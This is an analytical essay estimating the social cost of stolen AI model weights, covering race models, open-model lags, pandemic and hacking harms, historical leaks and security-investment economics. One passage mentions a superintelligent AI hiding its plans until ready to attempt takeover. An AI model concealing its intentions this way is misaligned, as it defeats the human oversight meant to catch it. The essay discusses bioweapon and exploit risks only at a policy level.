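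Mass surveillance and attacks on thousands of companies at once need a great deal of computing power, so few groups other than states could carry them out. This gives states an advantage over criminals who must rent their chips. Even a state with too few chips to compete with OpenAI for customers may have plenty for its intelligence agencies.

A thief would need little computing power to get help with a biological weapon from a stolen model. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The thief would still need enough chips to load the model, but after that a few dozen answers would cost almost nothing. A lack of laboratory skill and materials would hold such a thief back much more than the price of running the model.

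## Does a theft make the AI race more dangerous?

A theft could do harm even if nobody misused the stolen model, because it could change how quickly and how carefully AI developers work.

### How losing a lead could reduce safety

Suppose one developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival. It could spend six months testing its next model and fixing the problems it finds, and still finish first. If the rival steals the weights and catches up, the developer can't take those six months without falling behind. The rival is in the same position, so both have a reason to hurry. The rival may also be less careful and may not know about flaws the developer had already found.

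Several things could stop this chain of events. The developer might never have planned to use its lead to work on safety. If it doesn't discover the theft, it has no new reason to hurry. The rival may also have too few chips to make full use of its copy. Anthropic argues that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. If so, a theft could remove only those few months of lead, whereas Gekker and colleagues warn that it could erase years of technological advantage.

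Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the national-security version of this argument in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research by itself, shortly before AI began to improve very quickly. China could then automate its own research and erase the American lead. Because a few months' advantage might decide a military contest, both countries would rush and skip precautions. Aschenbrenner expected a lead of one to two years to leave a reasonable margin for safety, but thought there would be none if the lead were only one to two months.

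In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Their statements make it more believable that a company with a secure lead would use some of that lead for safety, though none of these leaders has yet had to show that their company would.

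### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would choose. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

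score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

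Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

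*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

Now suppose that everyone's capability is public. The most capable team wins, but its safety depends on the gap *Δ* between it and the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, and its expected value would be about the same number. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can raise its safety until those two values are equal:

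*s* − *Δ* = *s* × (1 − *e*), so *s* = *Δ* / *e*

Again, the highest possible value is 1. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take bigger risks. The table gives the risk of disaster for purely illustrative inputs, with *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
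| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

Extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking big risks.

The result about the size of the leader's lead is the most relevant to theft. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1 and everyone knows it, the risk rises to 90%. The number of teams matters only if the theft brings in a new competitor, which would need chips and researchers as well as the weights.

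The results about information are harder to apply. A thief learns how good the leader's AI is but also becomes more capable, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability can't pass from one team to another. The teams also don't decide whether to enter the race or how much to invest, so their model can't be used to test the main opposing argument, that the prospect of theft discourages racing.

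### The case that weak security slows the race

In *Hot Take*, Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much profit or military advantage by training one, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful AI might dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to be first. Each improvement in security moves the world closer to the second extreme.

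A country's incentive to race depends on how much better winning is than losing, and theft can change the value of both. As an invented example, suppose a government values winning at 100 and losing at 20, a difference of 80. If the loser could steal the winner's model, winning might be worth 80 and losing 40, a difference of 40. With a 50% chance of theft, the average difference is 60. Security that cuts the chance to 10% raises the average difference to 76, so better security could make both sides try harder to win.

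Gan (2026) reaches a related result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which considers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative calculation, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. The developers would choose the slower pace without this rule if they all immediately published every advance in capability, because nobody could then get ahead and each would take full account of the risk its research added. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, so only the comparison between the two paces is informative.

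Secrecy can also make rivals hurry. A government that can't see another country's best model may assume the worst, and stealing the model would let it find out what the model can do. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis gives some support to the idea that secrecy speeds up a race. They study two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is high enough, the leading firm may slow down, let its rival catch up and then move forward with it at a safe pace, so a close race can be a careful one. But the longer the firms can hide their internal progress, the harder it is to sustain that safe pace, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before the other responds.

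Another objection to strong security is that it could concentrate power. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, warns that a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming advantage if AI progress accelerates steeply enough. A single company or government might then face no effective opposition. A theft that kept a second party in the race could prevent this, which could benefit everyone else enormously. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project also wants to spread power across more companies and countries, as part of a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until 2040.

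### Replies to that case

Weak security hasn't stopped people from investing. Jordan finds it puzzling that OpenAI raised $40 billion even though states could almost certainly steal its models. One explanation is that a developer expects to keep most of its business after a theft. Even if a theft were certain, the hypothetical $10 billion loss would be a small part of Anthropic's value. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* similarly argues that forcing developers to share their research would discourage them less than supporters of the idea think, because going first would still be an advantage. A government seeking military superiority might care more about theft than an investor does.

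Theft is also quite different from the sharing in Gan's calculation. Gan assumes that every developer publishes its findings immediately and completely. A thief gets one model, perhaps months late, and keeps its own work secret, while other developers get nothing. If the theft brings a new competitor to the frontier, Gan's figures imply that it would increase the danger rather than reduce it, since a fourth developer raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals.

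The timing of better security also matters. In an online debate about protecting weights, one participant argued that the real choice is between strong security early and strong security late. In their scenario, a company trying mainly to make money builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and China steals it. The US government then takes over the company's security and protects later models from theft, but China has already caught up, so the two countries are in a close race with much to gain from winning. Protecting the first model would have kept the American lead larger and strengthened the US position in negotiations.

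In another participant's example, a company has an AI that does 90% of its AI research and needs eight months at full speed to reach superintelligence. A rival steals the AI but has a fifth of the computing power, so it would need 40 months. The company is unsure of these figures, however, and thinks the rival might need only five months. Without the theft, the rival would have needed at least another 12 months to build a similar AI, so the company could have counted on 17 months instead of five and spent more than half its computing power on safety.

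The same debate raised the idea that stealing a model reassures the thief, much as counting another country's nuclear warheads can. Unlike a warhead count, though, a theft gives the thief a working copy that can help build the next model. Rivals could learn about each other's progress in safer ways. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that developers let researchers at rival companies use their internal models without handing over the weights. The essay says this would probably speed up AI progress at first, by letting companies that had fallen behind compete again. It would also be hard to check that a company was sharing its best model. Even the AI Futures Project, which would publish nearly all AI research, would keep the weights secret. In its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, it expects weight security to be necessary once AI matches top human experts.

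More transparency doesn't always help. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) summarises a study of two firms that would both prefer to stop before a disaster. If the firms trust each other only moderately, getting news about the rival faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take a position between the two sides. They would protect weights against terrorists and disloyal employees but not try to keep out superpowers. Keeping superpowers out could take years, drive away foreign researchers and increase the risk of escalation. They expect the US and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They list weight theft among the covert steps a state might take.

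Theft fits poorly into this deterrence because sabotage stops or delays a project, while theft leaves it running and gives another country the result. Hendrycks and colleagues find theft by a superpower "concerning", and they warn that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Their case for tolerating some theft rests mostly on the sacrifices needed to prevent it, and gives little reason to think that theft makes the race safer.

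### The cost to one country and to the world

Suppose a theft costs an American developer $10 billion, including $6 billion in profit that moves to a Chinese rival. The US loses $10 billion, but the world loses only $4 billion, because the $6 billion is a transfer.

Military and political power is harder to count. American officials would see a lost lead as a loss, while Chinese officials would see it as a gain. The change is a pure transfer only if it doesn't matter to other people which country leads. Anthropic, which would profit from an American lead, bases its case for one on the view that it does matter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company describes a 12- to 24-month US lead by 2028 as one possible future and says such a lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

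A disaster caused by a reckless race could hurt people everywhere, including in the country that stole the model. About 96% of people live outside the United States, so an American official who counted only harm to Americans would leave out most of the harm. Such an official could underestimate how much a global disaster would harm the world, and overestimate how much worse off the world would be if China gained on the United States. Depending on which error is larger, a government acting only for its own citizens could value security too much or too little.

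### How confident can one be?

A theft probably makes the race more dangerous if the stolen model can speed up AI research, the thief has enough chips to use it, and the leader loses time it would have spent on safety. Weak security could make the race safer only if developers expect theft and hold back because of it, and the amount investors have put into AI suggests that developers don't hold back much. The theft of an older model that rivals are about to match probably has little effect either way.

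This judgement deserves moderate confidence at best. Nobody has seen how developers or governments respond to a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, and the results of the mathematical models mostly follow from their assumptions. The argument about power is also hard to dismiss, because one unchecked government or company could do lasting harm. An estimate of the external cost should therefore count the effect on the race separately and allow that it may be a benefit.

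The strongest evidence that a theft makes the race more dangerous would be a developer with a clear lead that delayed a valuable model for safety reasons, then sped up because a rival had caught up. If leading developers kept racing even when they were far ahead, a theft would take away little time for safety. If investors or governments cut their spending because they expected theft, the argument that weak security slows the race would be much stronger.

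A theft would matter more if developers were trying to agree to slow down. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need the consent of several well-funded developers in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. If a theft brought another developer to the frontier, that developer's consent would be needed too, and it would already have shown it was willing to steal.

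## How large is the gap?

To estimate the external cost of a theft, take each kind of harm that it could do to outsiders. Multiply the probability that the theft adds by the damage the harm would do, then sum the results:

external cost = sum over harms of (probability with the theft − probability without it) × damage

The subtraction limits the total to the harm that the theft adds. If a group of attackers would succeed 3% of the time with a stolen model and 2% of the time with openly released ones, the theft accounts for one percentage point. γ is the external cost divided by the private loss.

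### One pandemic and some hacking

The hypothetical developer from earlier expects to lose $10 billion from a theft. Two harms to outsiders are enough to show how the estimate works. A pandemic is very unlikely but would be enormously expensive, while extra hacking is likely but would cost much less.

In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, the economists Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16.1 trillion if the country largely contained it by the autumn of 2021. Lost output made up $7.6 trillion. The rest was the value of lost health, including $4.4 trillion for early deaths at $7 million per life.

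Suppose a theft raises the chance of a pandemic this costly by 0.5 percentage points. That adds 0.5% of $16 trillion, or $80 billion, to the external cost. If the theft also leads to $10 billion of extra damage from hacking, the external cost is $90 billion and γ is 9. If the chance of a pandemic instead rises by 0.01 percentage points, the pandemic risk adds $1.6 billion, the external cost is $11.6 billion, and γ is about 1.2.

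| Added chance of a pandemic (percentage points) | External cost, including hacking | γ if the developer loses $1 billion | γ if it loses $10 billion | γ if it loses $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | $11.6 billion | 12 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | $26 billion | 26 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | $90 billion | 90 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | $170 billion | 170 | 17 | 3.4 |

Nobody has measured the probability in the first column, and people can reasonably disagree about it by a factor of 50. For a theft to cause a pandemic, the weights have to reach someone who will try to start one, that person has to succeed where they would have failed without the model, and the disease has to spread around the world. Estimates of 10%, 10% and 50% for these steps give 0.5 percentage points, while estimates of 5%, 1% and 20% give 0.01. Laboratory trials can help estimate the second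 probability, but not who would obtain the weights or what that person would want. The existing evidence on the second probability is mixed and mostly concerns older models.

This uncertainty isn't a reason to use the lower figure. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 90% chance that 0.01 is right and a 10% chance that 0.5 is. The average is 0.059 points, which makes γ about 1.9. Most of the expected harm from a pandemic comes from the 0.5 figure, even though the sceptic thinks it unlikely.

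The damage figure matters less. Cutler and Summers counted only American losses, while the social cost of a theft includes everyone's. *A finance and health collaboration to counter pandemic threats* (Hutubessy, Agarwal and Aryaputri, 2024) cites an International Monetary Fund projection that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in output through 2024, and an estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Valuing each of those lives at $1 million, an invented average across rich and poor countries, brings the total to about $29 trillion. γ then rises from 9 to about 15 at the higher probability, and from 1.2 to 1.3 at the lower one. An engineered disease could be much worse than COVID-19.

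The last three columns of the table show how much the private loss matters. For a theft the developer never discovers, γ could be enormous. To describe thefts in general, one should therefore divide the average external cost by the average private loss rather than average the ratios.

The table leaves out any effect of a theft on the race between AI developers. That effect could raise or lower the external cost, and it could outweigh everything else. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, changing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would change the expected cost by $100 billion.

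### When one firm's loss is another's gain

For many business secrets, such as a customer list or a manufacturing process, the owner loses more from a theft than society does. Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, explain why with a simple model. A firm would lose *L* if its secret got out. It spends *x* on preventing theft and *y* on preventing accidental disclosure and reverse engineering, which means working out the secret by studying the product. If *p* and *q* are the chances of losing the secret in these two ways, the firm tries to minimise

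(*p* + *q* − *pq*) × *L* + *x* + *y*

The firm treats all of *L* as a loss. But rivals can use the information productively, and consumers benefit when they do. Reducing the firm's total cost therefore doesn't always help society.

Friedman and colleagues give the example of a court case about the chemical company du Pont. A competitor hired a pilot to photograph a du Pont plant that was still under construction, hoping to learn a secret process. The court ruled against the competitor even though the flight wasn't trespassing. Friedman and colleagues think the ruling made economic sense because, without legal protection, du Pont might have spent too much on roofing over the site and the competitor would have had a reason to keep paying for flights, and neither expense would have produced anything useful.

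The same correction applies to weights. Suppose that $8 billion of the developer's $10 billion loss is a gain to others: rivals earn $6 billion more profit, and customers save $2 billion through lower prices. If nobody misuses the model, the social cost is only $2 billion. A developer that spends as if it were $10 billion spends too much from society's point of view. More generally, with *τ* standing for transfers divided by the private loss,

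social cost / private loss = 1 + γ − *τ*

In this example *τ* is 0.8. If γ is 9, the social cost is 9.2 times the private loss, so the transfers hardly matter. If γ is 1.2, the social cost is 1.4 times the private loss. If γ is below 0.8, the private loss exceeds the social cost, so the developer cares too much about the theft. A transfer can't be larger than the loss it comes from, so whenever γ is above 1, the developer cares too little, whatever *τ* is.

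A theft can also have economic effects that aren't transfers. Lower prices may attract customers who would otherwise have gone without the service. Their benefit has no matching loss, so it reduces the external cost. But developers who expect theft may invest less in new models, which could hurt future customers. Friedman and colleagues point out the same conflict for ordinary secrets, where more competition today can mean less invention later, but they don't establish which effect is larger.

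Weights therefore differ from an ordinary secret only if the stolen copy can hurt people other than the developer's rivals and customers, and if that harm is larger than the transfers. Both conditions depend on who steals the weights. A company that steals a model to sell a cheaper chatbot creates large transfers but may do little other harm, especially if it keeps some safeguards. A state that secretly uses the model for spying takes no customers from the developer, so there are few transfers to subtract, and even modest harm to the state's targets could exceed the developer's loss.

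### The case for a small gap

A theft makes little difference if anyone can soon download a model that is just as good. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview. In Lambert's view, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert had concluded that a leak of Mythos's weights in April would have increased hacking, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

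Open models follow closed ones quickly. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found in May that open models had trailed by an average of four months since the start of the year. Mozilla, which promotes open source, reports a similar lag of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

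Suppose a dangerous model in the wrong hands adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a pandemic each year, along with $10 billion a year in hacking damage. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, the theft is responsible for only four months of harm. The external cost falls from $90 billion to $30 billion, and γ falls from 9 to 3. If the model instead adds 0.01 points a year, the external cost over those four months is $3.9 billion and γ is about 0.4. The $8 billion of transfers is then larger than the harm, and the developer has reason to spend too much on security.

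The harm could be smaller still. The four-month calculation assumes that attacks happen at a steady rate, so four more months of access means more attacks. If the same attackers would otherwise have carried out the same, equally damaging attacks with the open model four months later, the theft only brings the harm forward. At an interest rate of 4% a year, having $90 billion of damage four months early costs society about $1.2 billion.

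A short lag before open models catch up also reduces the developer's loss, because a model is worth less when rivals are about to match it. The external cost and the private loss could both fall by two-thirds, leaving γ unchanged. Fast-following open models are therefore better evidence of a smaller dollar loss to outsiders than of a smaller outsider share of the harm.

Wider access to AI also has benefits. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that open models may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices, for example by detecting fraudulent emails or checking computer logs for signs of an attack. A $200-a-month subscription can't do this at that scale. Hugging Face, which has an interest in the question because it hosts open models, similarly argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that they give defenders abilities attackers can already get. Mozilla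 describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

These benefits come from publishing a model, however, and most thefts wouldn't provide them. A spy agency that keeps its copy secret, for example, doesn't help farmers or protect hospitals. Even if a thief did publish the weights, large companies would probably hesitate to build products on a model they knew was stolen, but criminals would use it anyway. The benefits of a leaked model would therefore be smaller than those of an officially released model with the same abilities.

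### What can happen in a few months

The published lags may be too short to measure the harm from a theft. Raschka starts counting on the day a closed model becomes publicly available, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief could steal one of these private models. If it did so three months before release and an open equivalent appeared four months after, the thief would be ahead of open models for seven months. In the example with 0.5 percentage points a year, γ would be about 5 instead of 3.

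The lag also seems longer for some of the abilities that matter most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model it had tested by this summer was four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private data. This may be because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. If so, a general index built from public tests would make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

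The Decoder reported that AISI sees the lag as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If they use it well, the same attack would face better defences four months later, and the assumption that it would do the same damage would be wrong.

An experiment with GLM-5.3 shows how quickly attackers could use such an opportunity. The model's task was to exploit Firefox flaws for which developers had published fixes that hadn't yet reached users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it, so a working browser attack is only one step towards real harm.

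Lambert has also become less confident that an early leak of Mythos would have been harmless. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert still largely defends the original argument but no longer thinks "fine" is the right word, and now expects an expensive change in how the industry works with software. Much of the rise in disclosures may be good news, since defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. But if the industry needs months of difficult work to adapt, a theft that takes away some of those months does real harm.

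Some harms also allow more time to react than others. The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminal hacking with open models will cause some billions of dollars of damage, but argues that people can respond to the problem as it develops. It contrasts this with an attempted takeover by a superintelligent AI, where waiting for clear signs would be foolish because a capable AI would hide its plans until it was ready. A pandemic falls between the two. Doctors would notice it, but perhaps only after it had spread too far to contain, and someone trying to start one would need to succeed only once during the months of extra access.

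The length of the thief's lead can determine whether the external cost exceeds the private loss. The sceptic who gives the higher pandemic risk only a 10% chance of being right would expect about $19 billion of harm per year of access. With a private loss of $10 billion, that gives a γ of about 0.6 for a four-month lead and 1.1 for a seven-month lead. γ therefore exceeds 1 only if the thief would be ahead for more than about six months or the pandemic risk is higher than the sceptic thinks. Both are more plausible for a powerful unreleased model than for one that has been on sale for half a year. If open models have already caught up, a theft has almost no external cost.

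### The NSA's hacking tools

The Shadow Brokers' leak of April 2017 included EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, and the WannaCry attack used it four weeks later. Britain's National Audit Office investigated the attack in 2017 and found that it had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. The office estimated that the trusts had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

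NotPetya, a second attack that used the tool, followed in June. It started in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. Andy Greenberg's 2018 Wired article, *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The drug company Merck lost $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million.

The NSA lost a valuable way of spying, but it had no customers to lose and didn't compensate the victims. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, but both attacks still succeeded within 11 weeks of the leak because many organisations hadn't installed the fix on all their computers.

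Some of the $10 billion in harm would have happened without the leak. NotPetya could also spread by stealing passwords, and the US government blamed it on Russia's military, which might have found another tool. A spy agency's loss is hard to compare with a company's because the agency doesn't sell anything.

A stolen model would be harder to stop than EternalBlue, but also harder to run. EternalBlue relied on particular flaws, so installing one update stopped it. No update can do the same for a stolen model, which could be used to look for new flaws after people fixed the old ones. But almost any computer could run EternalBlue, a small program, while a leading AI model needs expensive chips.

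### Urenco's centrifuge designs

In the early 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Khan had access to designs for Urenco's centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can also enrich uranium for bombs, and took what he had learned to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 170 warheads.

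Khan's network also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2004 that Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type before it gave up its weapons programme.

Urenco's commercial loss was probably small, because Pakistan wanted the technology to build bombs, not to compete for Urenco's customers. Urenco is still one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium. The harm to others is much harder to estimate. No country has used a weapon made with the stolen technology, and some people believe that Pakistan's weapons have helped prevent a large war with India. γ would again depend on a small change in the probability of an enormous disaster.

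Pakistan also needed years of work and many specialised parts from foreign suppliers to turn the designs into working machines, which gave governments chances to notice and interfere. A thief who already has enough chips could start using stolen model weights within days. On the other hand, nobody was about to publish equally good centrifuge designs, whereas AI companies now publish models that are a few months behind the best. The availability of substitutes may greatly reduce the harm from stolen weights, but it would have done little to reduce the harm from Khan's theft.

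Both precedents are also well known because the consequences were so serious. Many secrets leak and hurt only their owners, and those cases attract much less attention. The two examples therefore show that outsiders can bear most of the harm from a theft, but not how often this happens.

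## How far does the gap lower spending on security?

A developer that ignores the harm to other people has a reason to spend too little on security. The size of the shortfall depends on how much each extra dollar reduces the chance of theft. Economists often study this with the model from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002).

### The Gordon-Loeb model

A company has some information to protect, such as a list of customers or the weights of an AI model. Someone tries to steal it with probability *t*, and a theft would cost the company *λ* dollars. The product of the two is the potential loss, *L* = *t* × *λ*. If an attack is certain, *L* equals the cost of a theft.

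The information's vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra on security. Spending an extra *z* dollars lowers that probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), which economists call the breach function. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough spending can bring the probability as close to zero as the company likes, but never to zero.

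The company wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

*S*(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*

One more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by −*S*′(*z*) × *L*, where *S*′ is the slope of the breach function. The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

−*S*′(*z*\*) × *L* = 1

If even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero. This can happen because the information is worth little or because it is too hard to protect. In one of the two families of breach functions that Gordon and Loeb study, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), spending barely lowers the chance of a breach when *v* is close to 1. A company might then do better to protect moderately vulnerable information. Similarly, a developer facing an attacker who is nearly sure to succeed may sensibly give up on stopping that attacker and concentrate on weaker ones.

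The model has two limits that matter for AI. It treats the number of attacks as fixed, so the company can make theft harder but can't deter attempts. It also assumes a company cares only about average losses. Gordon and Loeb say it isn't meant for national assets or catastrophes, because people will pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. The model therefore tends to understate what society should spend if a theft could lead to a pandemic.

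### The 37% rule

Without extra security, the company expects to lose *v* × *L*. The model's best-known result is Gordon and Loeb's proof that, for both of their families of breach functions, the optimal amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* of this expected loss, or about 37%.

The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the rule to many other breach functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a guide to the model. The rule requires the breach function to be log-convex, as Ebel and Mitra (2022) explain in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. A breach function is log-convex if each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. If the first $10,000 cuts the risk by 20%, the next $10,000 can cut the remaining risk by at most 20%.

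The proof is short. Let *y* be the expected loss that remains once the company has spent the best amount, *z*\*. The last dollar saved one dollar, which is a fraction 1/*y* of what remains. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction. The remaining loss therefore can't be more than

*y* ≤ *vL* × *e*^(−*z*\*/*y*), so *z*\* ≤ *y* × ln(*vL*/*y*)

The right-hand side is largest when *y* is *vL*/*e*, and it then equals *vL*/*e*.

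Without log-convexity the rule can fail, as Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. In Willemson's counterexamples, a fixed sum *b* buys complete safety:

*S* = *v* × (1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* if *z* is less than *b*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that *k* is 2 and that complete safety costs $256,000, which is also the company's expected loss. The first $128,000 removes three quarters of the risk. The second $128,000 removes the last quarter, which is a smaller reduction but a larger share of the risk that remained. The company's best choice is to spend $128,000, or 50% of its expected loss. Willemson shows that the best spending can get arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss under all the original assumptions, and arbitrarily close to 100% without a technical assumption about the function's smoothness.

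A developer therefore can't defend a small security budget by quoting the 37% rule unless it knows something about its own breach function. The rule also sets only a maximum, which depends on whose losses one counts.

### Adding the harm to other people

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015) added external costs in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. If outsiders lose γ dollars for every dollar that the company loses, and there are no transfers, the total loss is (1 + γ) × *L*. Society then wants to spend until

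−*S*′(*z*) × (1 + γ) × *L* = 1

The best amount of security spending is therefore higher for society than for the company. At the company's best amount, the last dollar saves the company one dollar, so it saves society 1 + γ dollars. Each further dollar saves less than the one before, but spending more is worthwhile for society until society's saving from the last dollar falls to one dollar.

The 2015 paper gives a numerical example that uses the other family of breach functions, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β. The vulnerability *v* is 0.64, α is 0.00001, β is 1 and the company's potential loss is $400,000. Solving the condition for the best amount gives

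*z*\* = (√(α × *v* × *L*) − 1) / α = (√2.56 − 1) / 0.00001 = $60,000

That spending lowers the chance of a breach from 64% to 40%. If outsiders lose as much as the company does, γ is 1 and the total loss is $800,000. The best level of spending for society is then $126,274, and the company spends 52% less than that. The paper's text misprints one of its figures, but its table is correct. The same formula also gives the results for larger values of γ.

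| γ | Best spending for society | Chance of a breach at that spending | Company's shortfall | Net saving if the company spent that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | 40% | None | None |
| 1 | $126,274 | 28% | 52% | $27,000 |
| 10 | $431,000 | 12% | 86% | $859,000 |
| 100 | $1.51 million | 4% | 96% | $13.1 million |

The company spends $60,000 in every row, because γ doesn't affect its own losses. When γ is 10, the best amount for society is $431,000. A company that looked only at its own finances wouldn't spend that much, because it would expect to lose $256,000 with no extra security.

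A large shortfall in security spending can cause society only a small loss. When γ is 1, the company spends less than half of what it should, but fixing this would reduce the total cost of breaches and security by only 7%, because the missing dollars are the least productive ones. When γ is 100, fixing the shortfall would reduce the total cost by 81%.

Spending rises much more slowly than γ because of the square root in the formula. For this example, the formula simplifies to

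best spending = $160,000 × √(1 + γ) − $100,000

and the chance of a breach is 40% divided by √(1 + γ). Making the total loss four times as large only halves the chance of a breach that society should accept. This also makes the answer less sensitive to uncertainty about γ. The earlier illustrative estimates of 1.2 and 9 differ by a factor of 7.5, but they imply best spending of $137,000 and $406,000, which differ by a factor of three.

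Transfers can reverse the result. If outsiders suffer no harm and 80% of the company's loss is a gain to its rivals and customers, society loses only $80,000 from a breach. The company's $60,000 of security would save society only $19,200 on average. Even the first dollar would save society 51 cents, so society would be better off if the company spent nothing.

Multiplying every dollar figure by 25,000 scales the company up to the hypothetical developer with a $10 billion loss and leaves the percentages unchanged. The developer would spend $1.5 billion, while society would want it to spend $10.8 billion if γ were 10. These figures can't serve as a budget because they assume that halving the chance of a theft from its starting level costs $2.5 billion, and no published study has measured the actual cost.

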